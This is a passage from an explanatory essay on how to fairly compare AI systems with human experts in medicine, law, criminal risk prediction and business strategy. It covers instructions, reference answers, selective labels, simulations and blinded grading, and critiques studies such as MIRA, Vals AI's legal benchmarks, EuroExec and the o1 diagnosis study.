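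MIRA still led in diagnosis against the board-certified panel, but by less than against the mixed panel. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA was right in 87.8 percent of the shared cases, the board-certified panel in 78.1 percent and the mixed panel in 71.1 percent. The case counts in the supplement give 71.7 percent for the mixed panel, which makes MIRA's lead about 16 points over the mixed panel and just under 10 over the board-certified panel. MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the board-certified panel alone in 18, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases. With only four physicians, it is harder to say how other specialists would have done.

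This diagnostic lead is better evidence of ability than the medication result, because "name the diagnosis" is much the same question for a doctor and a model. But the lead still depends on how easily each side could gather the facts. One referee described the task as "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Kather replied that both sides had identical options, and that the team had limited MIRA, but not the physicians, to 20 conversational turns.

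Two sides can have the same options but need very different amounts of work to use them. Hospitals usually let a doctor order a standard panel of blood tests in one step. The simulation had no panels, so both sides had to choose from about 250 individual tests. To order more tests, MIRA only had to write a longer list, while a physician had to tick more boxes. In the median case, MIRA missed 50 percent of the blood tests in the original record, and the board-certified physicians missed 71 percent. Some of that difference may be due to the extra work of ticking boxes. By Grove and Meehl's rule, a bias toward the winning side weakens the result, so the interface is a good reason to doubt the exact size of MIRA's lead.

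Another referee saw MIRA's extra blood tests as a fault, because an agent that becomes more accurate by ordering more tests may simply be expensive. The reply was partly convincing. MIRA did order more blood tests that were not in the original record than the physicians did, but the physicians ordered more unrecorded scans, which usually cost more than blood tests and can expose patients to radiation. MIRA ordered fewer unrecorded scans than the board-certified panel in 42 percent of cases and more in 7 percent.

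The first version also counted the operations and other procedures each side requested without penalising unnecessary ones. The authors added precision and a score that counted each unnecessary request twice as heavily as a missed one. MIRA still outperformed the physicians. According to the supplement, it requested 115 of the 224 procedures in the records, while the board-certified panel requested 82. For patients with an inflamed gallbladder, 93 percent of MIRA's requests matched the record, compared with 65 percent of the physicians'.

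MIRA's prompt may explain more than the medication result. It instructed MIRA to "suggest a comprehensive list of lab values", including those that emergency departments normally take on admission, so MIRA ordered broadly partly because it was told to. The prompt also instructed it to cover antibiotics, painkillers and supportive measures where guidelines recommend them, and the study then scored both sides on how well they followed guidelines. MIRA averaged 81 percent and the board-certified physicians 46 percent.

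Some of the widest gaps were in painkillers, which the prompt listed. In appendicitis, MIRA met the guideline for pain relief in 92 percent of cases and the physicians in 24 percent. The prompt did not list blood thinners, the central treatment for pulmonary embolism, a dangerous clot in the lung. MIRA's lead there was only 97 to 87 percent and could easily be chance. This suggests that the prompt worked as a checklist, but the pattern is not consistent. The prompt also listed antibiotics, yet MIRA and the physicians were close on antibiotics for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and far apart on antibiotics for urinary infections. To find out, the team would have to give some physicians the same checklist.

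A referee asked the authors to survey the physicians about how realistic the simulation was. The authors declined because the physicians might no longer remember it accurately. They also argued that completing the cases was a "strong implicit validation" of its realism. That argument is weak, since people can complete an unrealistic exercise. The missing medication lists also suggest that the physicians understood at least one part of the task differently from the researchers.

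*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* makes a narrower main claim in its published abstract than in its original one, which a referee quoted as saying that MIRA was "significantly outperforming six human physicians". The published abstract says that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulations, but does not claim that it beat them at ordering medicines.

### Predicting who will reoffend

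Two studies on crime show that how researchers present a task can matter a lot, even when both sides give the same kind of simple answer. American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared one such tool, COMPAS, with people recruited online, who needed no legal expertise.

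Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and the participant predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right and how accurate they had been so far. They were right about 62 percent of the time on average, and the majority vote of 20 participants was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool, was right about 65 percent of the time. It did no better than a group of untrained people, which casts doubt on its value.

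In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions and found almost the same result. They then tried other sets of defendants, removed the immediate feedback and gave some participants more information about each defendant. The statistical tools beat people on all three of the other datasets, and the gap was particularly wide when people received no feedback.

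Feedback matters partly because it teaches people the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group. In the original experiment, slightly under half of the defendants reoffended, so people who guessed "yes" about half the time were close to the base rate. In one of the new tests, on violent crime, only about 11 percent did. A person who answered "no" every time would be right about 89 percent of the time without distinguishing one defendant from another.

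Suppose someone has no ability to tell the defendants apart and answers "yes" at random for 40 percent of them. If 11 percent reoffend, the expected accuracy is

0.4 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.578,

or about 58 percent. Without feedback, Lin and colleagues' participants scored roughly 60 percent on this test, while the statistical tool scored close to 90 percent. Much of that 30-point gap could come from not knowing that violent reoffending was rare. A statistical tool has this knowledge built in, because its developers fit it to past cases. People can get it from feedback, or the researchers can state it in the instructions.

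A second score can help separate the two problems. If researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, they can measure how often participants gave a higher probability to a defendant who reoffended than to one who did not. This score depends on how participants rank defendants, so overestimating everyone's risk by the same amount does not lower it.

What the case descriptions included also mattered. Dressel and Farid's short descriptions contained only a few facts, most of them useful, so the researchers had already partly decided what was relevant. When Lin and colleagues provided a richer set of risk factors, the algorithms outperformed people. A formula can give each extra fact a small, fixed weight, whereas a person has to decide which facts to ignore.

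Neither version is fair for every purpose. Judges often have long files and seldom learn quickly whether a prediction was right, so the version with more information and no feedback is closer to their work in court. Researchers who want to compare how well each side judges individual cases should tell both sides the base rate. Both experiments used members of the public, so neither shows how well judges or probation officers would have done.

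### Writing and piloting the instructions

Researchers should first decide what a complete answer contains and whether shorthand is acceptable. If the study's claim is about clinical decisions, "continue home meds" should count as a full answer from either side. If the claim is about paperwork, both sides need to be told that they must name every medicine and that shorthand will score nothing. To limit how much professional habits change the task, the instruction could read, "List each medicine the patient takes at home, with its dose, and say whether to continue, pause or stop it."

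The next step is a pilot, a small trial on cases that will not appear in the real test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* praises an object-recognition study that gave people and models matched trials, using images the researchers had checked in a separate pilot. A pilot for expert advice needs the AI system and a few people from the profession. The researchers should ask the people what they thought the task was, then look for sensible answers that scored badly. For MIRA, two or three physicians would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because the later panel so rarely listed any medicines.

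The pilot may show that the AI, rather than the human experts, misunderstands the task. For example, the AI may refuse to commit to one diagnosis, or give a correct answer in a format the scoring software can't read. Researchers should fix such problems before the test begins, because a score of zero for a misplaced bracket doesn't measure medical judgment.

Practice items let people learn the interface and the scoring rules before their answers count. The equivalent for a model is a set of worked examples in its prompt. If the experts get five practice cases with the correct answers, the model can get the same five. Researchers should decide in advance whether to continue feedback during the real test, since feedback at that stage is a form of training. If only the people receive it, they have an advantage on later cases over a model that starts each case afresh.

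The instructions should also state the form of the answer. A participant asked "What is wrong with this patient?" could give one diagnosis or ten, and may not know whether "pneumonia" is specific enough. A forecaster who says an event is "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 30 percent, so the instructions should ask for a number. They should also say whether participants may decline to answer, and how the researchers will score them if they do.

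A fair study revises the AI's prompt and the experts' instructions a similar number of times on the same practice cases, freezes both before the test and publishes them in full. Otherwise, developers may rewrite the prompt 20 times to raise the AI's score on practice cases, then give the experts a first draft. The prompt and the instructions can differ in length and wording. MIRA's prompt explained that a CT scan is more accurate than an ordinary chest X-ray, which a doctor doesn't need to be told, but a doctor may need to be shown where to order a CT scan.

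If the team can't agree on how much guidance is fair, it can test how much the guidance matters. It gives brief instructions to a randomly chosen half of the experts and detailed instructions to the other half, and runs the AI once with each version. Suppose the AI completes 70 percent of the required items with the brief version and the experts complete 20 percent. With the detailed version, the AI completes 95 percent and the experts complete 90. The AI's lead has fallen from 50 points to 5, so most of it came from the experts not knowing what the researchers wanted. If the experts had completed only 30 percent with the detailed version, unclear instructions would not explain the gap, and the researchers would have to look at effort, the interface or ability.

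## Choosing the reference answer in legal and strategic decisions

Even when the instructions are clear, researchers need a reference answer, which is the answer they treat as correct when they score responses. In most studies of diagnosis, they can use the diagnosis in a hospital's discharge record or a medical journal. An appeal or a plan to enter a new market has no such record. In law and business, the researchers' choice of reference answer can determine whether the AI or the human experts score higher.

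Researchers have four standards to choose from.

| Standard | What it measures | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Whether things went well after the decision | Lucky people, and people whose mistakes stay hidden |
| Expert consensus | Agreement with a group of professionals | People with the same training as that group |
| Written rule | Compliance with a statute, precedent or checklist | Whoever follows the text most literally, often an AI |
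| Simulation | Success under the designer's assumptions | Whoever's approach happens to suit those assumptions |

If experts write the reference answer, every disagreement with them counts as an error, even when the experts are wrong. Suppose a panel of lawyers answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An AI that gets all 100 right agrees with the panel on only 80 of them, so it scores 80 percent. Another lawyer also gets 80 right, but makes 15 of the panel's 20 mistakes because they had the same training. That lawyer disagrees with the panel on only 10 questions and scores 90 percent, which is higher than the AI's score even though the AI made no mistakes.

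Researchers can avoid this by asking experts to compare answers with each other instead of with a reference answer. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They clearly preferred the AI's answers to those of other professors. Salinas (2026) reports that they flagged 3.53 percent of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with 12.06 percent of the professors' answers. The AI's answers could be rated above the professors' because no professor's answer served as the reference. But the study measured what professors consider a good answer, and students might learn more from a different one.

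When a legal question is about how ordinary people use a word, a survey of ordinary people gives a better reference answer than a panel of lawyers. American judges often interpret a contract by the ordinary meaning of its words. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, compared models' interpretations with human judgments and found that the models often changed their answers when the form of the question changed, and that their agreement with people was moderate at best.

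### Giving a model the judges' appeal

The best-known comparison of AI with judges began as a study of judges alone. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

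The judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the same researchers reported the opposite pattern among 91 students at elite American law schools. Posner and Saran then gave nearly the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025).

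| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Mousicos (2025), in *Study*, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90 percent of cases and the students in 85 percent.

The judges' results are less precise than they look in the table. With about 16 judges for each defendant, a gap of 45 points has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of precedent as large as 30 points, and the precedent was deliberately weak, so it would be wrong to conclude that federal judges ignore precedent. The difference between judges and students is better supported, because a direct statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the two groups behaved alike.

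The AI side has a different weakness, because its answers all come from repeated runs of one model, GPT-4o, whereas the 31 judges each have their own views of the law. Repeated runs can show how stable GPT-4o is, but not how much AI systems differ from one another.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude drafted a summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the two researchers lightly edited. The summary attributes this behavior to the model's architecture. The experiment can't support that explanation, because it shows only that these prompts failed on this model. A different prompt or further training might have worked.

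### Who judged better

GPT-4o and the students did better than the judges if the reference answer is the precedent, but the judges win by definition if it is what experienced judges decide. Researchers cannot determine from the rulings which standard to use. The Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* said that the result highlights either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

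Posner and Saran lean toward seeing wisdom in judges' departures from a rule. In a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), they argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad result. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided much as students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes what it needs to prove, because students may be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personal qualities, which is what this experiment tested.

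The judges' written reasons give some support to the case for fallibility. A judge who thinks a defendant deserves mercy can say so, and the other side can answer the argument on appeal. None of these judges said so. Still, their silence doesn't prove that sympathy was a mistake, because judges may feel they must justify a fair result in purely legal terms. Posner made a related point in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said that AI learns from the "official story" in published opinions, which may differ from how judges really decide.

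An experiment like this can test consistency without a reference answer. If researchers change a fact that everyone agreed beforehand was irrelevant, the ruling should stay the same. GPT-4o passed this test and the judges did not. But consistency alone isn't enough, since a program that upheld every conviction would also pass.

### The car accident experiment

In the later experiment, reported in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges a more technical question. The judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. Imagining that they sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, they had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

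Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary for Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters*, they added that the judges were somewhat biased toward the person suing under both the rule and the standard. Judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to use the place of the accident instead.

Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, though some other models did not. In the lecture, Posner said the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

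The accident case is better evidence for the models than the war crimes appeal was. Under Wyoming's rule, the question has a right answer, and a judge who misses it has probably made an error. Mercy is also less likely to explain the judges' departures from the law, because they did not favour the more sympathetic party. Under South Dakota's standard, a judge may weigh several connections between the accident and each state. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that some departures may be a proper use of this discretion. A fair report should therefore give separate scores for answers under each state's law.

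The result still has limits. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that she does her own research and discusses cases with her law clerks. A judge working alone for 50 minutes has less help. The study of judges was published in 2022, so the case and its analysis may be in later models' training data. An easy way to check this would be to test the models on a new accident involving different states.

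### Legal research

Legal research is easier to score because a lawyer can check whether a statute or a court decision supports an answer. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons of AI systems and lawyers in 2025.

The February study covered seven tasks, including answering questions about documents, summarising them and researching company filings. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied more than 500 samples of work, and that Vals graded the answers automatically. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that the human lawyers came from Cognia Law, which provides legal services to other businesses.

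Harvey, a legal AI product, did best overall. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that the lawyers scored 70.1 percent on EDGAR research, which means finding information in the US government's database of company filings. Oliver, the only AI product that attempted this task, scored 55.2 percent, but it beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them. A single average over the seven tasks would hide how the comparison changes from task to task.

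The October study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), used 200 questions about American law, of the kind that lawyers meet in private practice, to compare lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Paul Weiss, Reed Smith and Paul Hastings were among the firms that helped to develop the questions, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). The lawyers came from a US law firm and did their research in the traditional way, with no generative AI allowed, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

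Vals scored each answer on three criteria:

- accuracy, meaning that it was correct and contained no incorrect elements (50 percent of the score)
- authoritativeness, meaning that valid legal sources supported it (40 percent)
- appropriateness, meaning that it was clear and ready to send to a client (10 percent)

The lawyers scored 69 percent overall and the four AI products between 74 and 78 percent.

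This total combines more than one standard. Accuracy and authoritativeness depend mostly on the law, while appropriateness depends on what graders think a client would want. The choice of weights can change which advisor wins. Suppose a lawyer scores 80 for accuracy, 60 for authoritativeness and 90 for appropriateness, and an AI scores 75, 80 and 70. With Vals's weights, the AI wins by 76.5 to 73. If accuracy counted for 80 percent and the others for 10 percent each, the lawyer would win by 79 to 75. Authors should therefore publish the separate scores, and readers should look at accuracy first if a wrong answer would do the most harm.

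### Objections to the legal research study

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* objected that the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. Vendors that can withdraw after seeing their scores are likely to do so when the scores are bad, so the published results would overstate how well the whole group performed.

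This bias is probably small, at least the part due to luck. If five equally good products took the test and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, dropping the lowest would raise the average by about 0.9 points, much less than the AI products' lead of five to nine points over the lawyers. The objection is stronger against anyone using the study to choose a product, because the best one may not be in it.

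The ban on lawyers using generative AI matters more. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Vals meant the lawyers to represent traditional manual research. That comparison makes sense for a firm that still works that way. But a firm whose lawyers already use ChatGPT needs to know how a lawyer with ChatGPT compares with ChatGPT alone, which the study didn't test.

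The mix of questions could also affect the result. Scott reported that people still did better on questions that needed deeper nuance, and *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* noted that the AI products struggled with questions covering several jurisdictions. Suppose an AI leads by 10 points on routine questions and trails by 10 on difficult ones. It wins by 6 points overall if 80 percent of the questions are routine, but loses by 2 if only 40 percent are. A firm that mostly handles disputes across several states should give questions covering several jurisdictions more weight than Vals did.

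### Outcomes that nobody can see

Researchers often see later outcomes, which look like the most objective standard, for only some decisions. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them before it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome, or label.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge learns that 50 of them have family support. Of these, 10 percent would miss their court date if released, compared with 60 percent of the other 50. The judge releases only the first 50, and 5 of them miss court. An algorithm trained on the files and outcomes of the released defendants would predict that only 10 of the 100 would miss court if the judge released everyone. The true number is 35, because 30 of the 50 jailed defendants would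 also have missed court, so the outcome data make the algorithm's advice look much safer than it is.

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of roughly 758,000 defendants in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, but some judges release many more people than others.

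The researchers used this to make a comparison they called contraction. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and selects the 10 with the highest predicted risk to be detained. If 7 of those 10 missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the 80 the strict judge released.

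This comparison is fair because the algorithm only moves people from release to jail, so the researchers know what happened to everyone who stays released. The comparison can't show whether the algorithm would be good at choosing which jailed defendants to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm ranked all the defendants. Crime, which in this study mainly meant missing court, could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or the number of people in jail could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. These estimates are less secure than the contraction results, because the researchers had to use similar people whom judges had released to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved.

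The study also considered judges' aims. A judge may release a sole parent despite some risk, because jail would harm the children. If researchers score only missed court dates, that decision looks like a mistake. An outcome is a fair standard only if it covers the aims the decision-maker should have pursued.

Companies, too, see the results only of the options they choose. A bank learns whether borrowers repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A board choosing between two factories sees results only from the one it builds. Few companies make enough similar decisions, allocated at random among managers, to use contraction.

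### EuroExec

Business outcomes are hard to compare, so researchers often let experts set the standard. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 413 decisions that a European executive might face. Forty-seven people with business experience wrote the questions from cases they had worked on. Each of them also wrote a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

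Two evaluators graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They marked it against the checklist, scored its general quality from 1 to 5 and ranked it against the other answers. An answer "solved" a question if it covered at least 60 percent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 for quality. The whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

For only 33 of the 413 questions did the author also write an ideal answer for the evaluators to grade.

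| Measure | Experts, 33 questions | Fable 5, same 33 questions | Fable 5, all 413 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% | 56.9% |
| Checklist points covered | 94.9% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.14 |
| Ranked first | 74.2% | 9.1% | 49.5% |

The paper's main results list the experts' 92.4 percent beside Fable 5's 56.9 percent, with a note that the experts answered a smaller set of questions. The fair comparison is with Fable 5's 39.4 percent on that smaller set. This widens the gap from about 35 points to 53, so the main results made the AI look better than they should have. Fable 5's rate of first places also depends on the set, because on the full set it was not ranked against human answers.

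But the 53-point gap has a more serious problem, and this one favours the experts. The person who answered each question had also written it and its checklist. An author who thinks a good plan must mention the works council will naturally mention it, so the 94.9 percent mostly shows that authors' answers match their own checklists. Another experienced executive, given only the question, might cover far fewer points.

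One question describes three ways for a German grocery chain to grow and asks for a one-page memo recommending one of them. The eight-point checklist includes spending for each of the five years, broken down by component, and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, neither of which the question asks for. One model recommended investing in Germany and running a small trial in Italy, and the evaluators gave its memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. A busy executive who wrote a clear page could have scored just as badly.

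The way the researchers selected questions also worked against the models. They accepted a question only if a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60 percent of its checklist on average. Authors rewrote the question or the checklist until it met this limit, which took about 30 attempts, and some may have added points that were hard to guess rather than important. Filtering questions this way is reasonable for making a hard AI test, but the researchers applied no such filter to people. If they had also rewritten questions until a junior manager failed them, the human baseline would have had a similar handicap.

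The quality scores depend less on the authors' checklists, and they show a much smaller gap, at 4.33 to 4.04. The 60 percent threshold also magnifies the difference. Fable 5 averaged 54.8 percent of the checklist, just under the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold might have turned many of its failures into passes. The experts scored so far above the threshold that lowering it would hardly have helped them.

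Still, the author's checklist is unlikely to be the only reason for the experts' lead. Evaluators ranked the experts' answers first 74 percent of the time, against six models. These rankings aren't fully independent of the checklist, because the same evaluators had just used it. They also often disagreed with each other. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well their rankings agreed, was 0.34, which means that two evaluators put a given pair of answers in the same order about two thirds of the time. But that disagreement would not by itself make them favour the human answers.

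*EuroExec* supports the narrow conclusion that these models covered far fewer of the points the question writers considered essential than the writers themselves did, but it doesn't establish how the models compare with executives in general. The researchers chose their experts from CVs and interviews and set their pay by the rates for early-career professionals, so some may have had little experience of running a company. To test the wider claim, Arnal and colleagues could give the 33 questions to executives who had never seen the checklists. The models' failure would be convincing if these executives also solved around 90 percent, but if they solved 50 percent, most of the gap would come from letting the question writers answer their own questions.

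### Running a simulated company

With a simulation, experts don't have to agree on the right answer, because the simulation calculates a result for every decision. Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues used one in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, published in Harvard Business Review in 2024. Their 344 human participants included university students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each ran a car company in a simulation based on the American market, aiming to raise the company's value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them.

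GPT-4o played the same game and beat the best human players on most business measures. But the board fired it sooner than it fired the strongest students, because GPT-4o coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. Whether it "outperformed" them therefore depends on the relative weight given to growth and survival. The designers also chose how often shocks happened. With fewer shocks, GPT-4o might have kept its job longer without making better decisions.

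The simulation also left out much of a chief executive's work, such as persuading a doubtful investor or noticing that a key manager is about to leave. It tested how well each side set prices, designed products and managed spending where equations determined the outcomes. A model good at those tasks could be a useful advisor on them, but the result doesn't show that it could run a car company.

Simulations have the great advantage of being repeatable. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave AI agents $500 to start a simulated vending machine business. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, but its worst run lost money, ending at $476. The human baseline was one person who played once and finished with $844. If the model had also played only once, the person could have won easily or lost badly, depending on the run. One person's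 single run is also very weak evidence of how other people would do.

A better test would put several executives and several AI systems through the same simulated markets, with the same shocks. The researchers would also publish the simulator's main assumptions and vary them, because a buyer should know if an AI wins only when customers respond strongly to price.

### Ranking business plans

An advisor may only need to say which of several plans is best. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), Anil Doshi and three colleagues tested this with two sets of 60 business models, descriptions of how a company would make money. AI had generated one set, and entrepreneurs had submitted the other to a competition. The researchers asked several language models to rank the plans, using different prompts and assigned roles, then compared their rankings with those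 of human experts.

Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined many of them, the rankings were much closer to the experts', a gain similar to the one from averaging forecasts.

Because the experts supplied the reference answer, the study measured only how closely the AI agreed with them. An AI that spotted a future success the experts had missed would have lost marks for it. The result is useful to competition organizers who want a cheaper way to reproduce their panel's first round. It is less useful to investors, who want to know which companies will make money, because agreement with a panel is only indirect evidence of that.

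Waiting to see which companies succeed would bring back the selective labels problem in another form. The winners of a competition receive money, publicity and introductions to investors, so the panel's favourites may succeed partly because the panel chose them. That would favour the experts over an AI with different preferences. Researchers could reduce this bias by collecting the experts' and the AI's rankings before the competition and comparing them only among entrants who won nothing. They would learn less about the best plans, but the experts would no longer influence the results.

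### Why one good outcome is weak evidence

A good decision can turn out badly, and a bad one can turn out well. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of earning €10 million and a 70 percent chance of losing €5 million. Its average result is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5,

or a loss of half a million euros. A company that cares only about the average result should turn it down. But if ten executives each approve such a project, about three of them will make €10 million and may look brilliant.

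One success should change a reader's opinion of an advisor only slightly. Suppose half of all advisors are good and succeed 60 percent of the time, while the rest are poor and succeed 40 percent of the time. After one success, the chance that an advisor is good rises from 50 to 60 percent. Each success multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After seven successes in ten decisions, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which still leaves roughly a one in six chance that the advisor is poor.

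Detecting a smaller difference takes far more decisions. If an AI's strategies succeed 60 percent of the time and an executive's succeed 50 percent of the time, researchers would need around 385 independent decisions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most executives don't make that many major strategic decisions in a career. The results also depend on how well other people carry out the plan and on what competitors do.

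Researchers can get more evidence from each decision by asking for predictions at the time. For the grocery chain, an executive and an AI could each state the probability that the Italian trial stores will reach a sales target in their first year, that labour costs will stay within budget and that a rival will cut prices. The company can check these predictions long before it knows whether the strategy worked. If a prediction depends on which plan the company adopts, both the executive and the AI should make it for the adopted plan, since no one will see what the other plan would have produced.

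## Grading open answers without favouring one side

A computer can score a probability by formula, but someone has to decide how many points a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan deserves. Graders who know an AI wrote an answer may mark it up or down for that reason. The scoring rules can also favour one side, even if graders don't know who or what wrote the answer.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. The grading was careful in the emergency-department experiment and much weaker in the one that produced the most quoted result.

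### Hiding who wrote the answer

The emergency-department experiment used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. It covered three stages: triage, when a nurse decides how urgent a case is; assessment by an emergency physician; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, two models (o1 and the older GPT-4o) and two attending physicians read the same text and listed possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians then graded the lists.

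A grader can often recognise a chatbot by its headings and full sentences, and a doctor by abbreviations. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove these clues. Software extracted each diagnosis from the written answer, and a language model spelled out abbreviations, turning "PE" into "pulmonary embolism". The software then put the diagnoses back into a ranked list and kept the first five.

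Rewriting can change an answer's meaning, so an emergency physician compared 100 rewritten lists with the originals. The meaning was the same in 99 of them. The software had turned the diagnoses in the other one into a list of follow-up tests, which the team corrected by hand.

This method works well for short lists. A legal memo or a treatment plan is harder to disguise, because its style is partly what the client or patient is paying for. If the study makes a claim about clarity, graders can score the content from a plain version and the clarity from the original.

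### Testing whether the blinding held

Researchers should ask graders to guess the source of each answer, with "can't tell" as an option. In the emergency experiment, one grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6 percent of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2 percent. The other chose it for 94.4 percent and guessed correctly for 3.1 percent. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had succeeded.

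That is mostly right, but the first grader's figures are a reason for caution. If both percentages are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed wrongly for only 1.2 percent, so about 93 percent of the guesses were correct. The second grader guessed correctly for 3.1 percent and wrongly for 2.5 percent, which is close to chance. Subtracting the percentage of wrong guesses from the percentage of correct ones gives a simple measure of failed blinding. Pure guessing would score 0, and a grader who always knew would score 100. The first grader scores 14 and the second less than 1.

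The first grader therefore seems to have recognised about one list in seven. Suppose this grader wrongly passed a tenth of the recognised AI lists and wrongly failed a tenth of the recognised human ones, and those verdicts stood. If the recognised lists were spread evenly, the AI's score would rise by about 1.5 points and the human score would fall by the same amount, widening the gap by about 3 points. That is a quarter of o1's lead over the better physician at triage and all of its lead at admission. The team could test for this by recalculating the scores without the recognised lists.

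### Using two graders and reporting their agreement

Two people should grade every answer separately before they discuss it. The difference between their first scores shows how much a result depends on the grader.

The graders used the Bond score, which runs from 0, when nothing on the list is close to the diagnosis, to 5, when the exact diagnosis is on it. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54 percent, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

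Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.51 for the emergency lists. That figure almost certainly includes partial credit for near misses, as the team's kappas for other experiments did.

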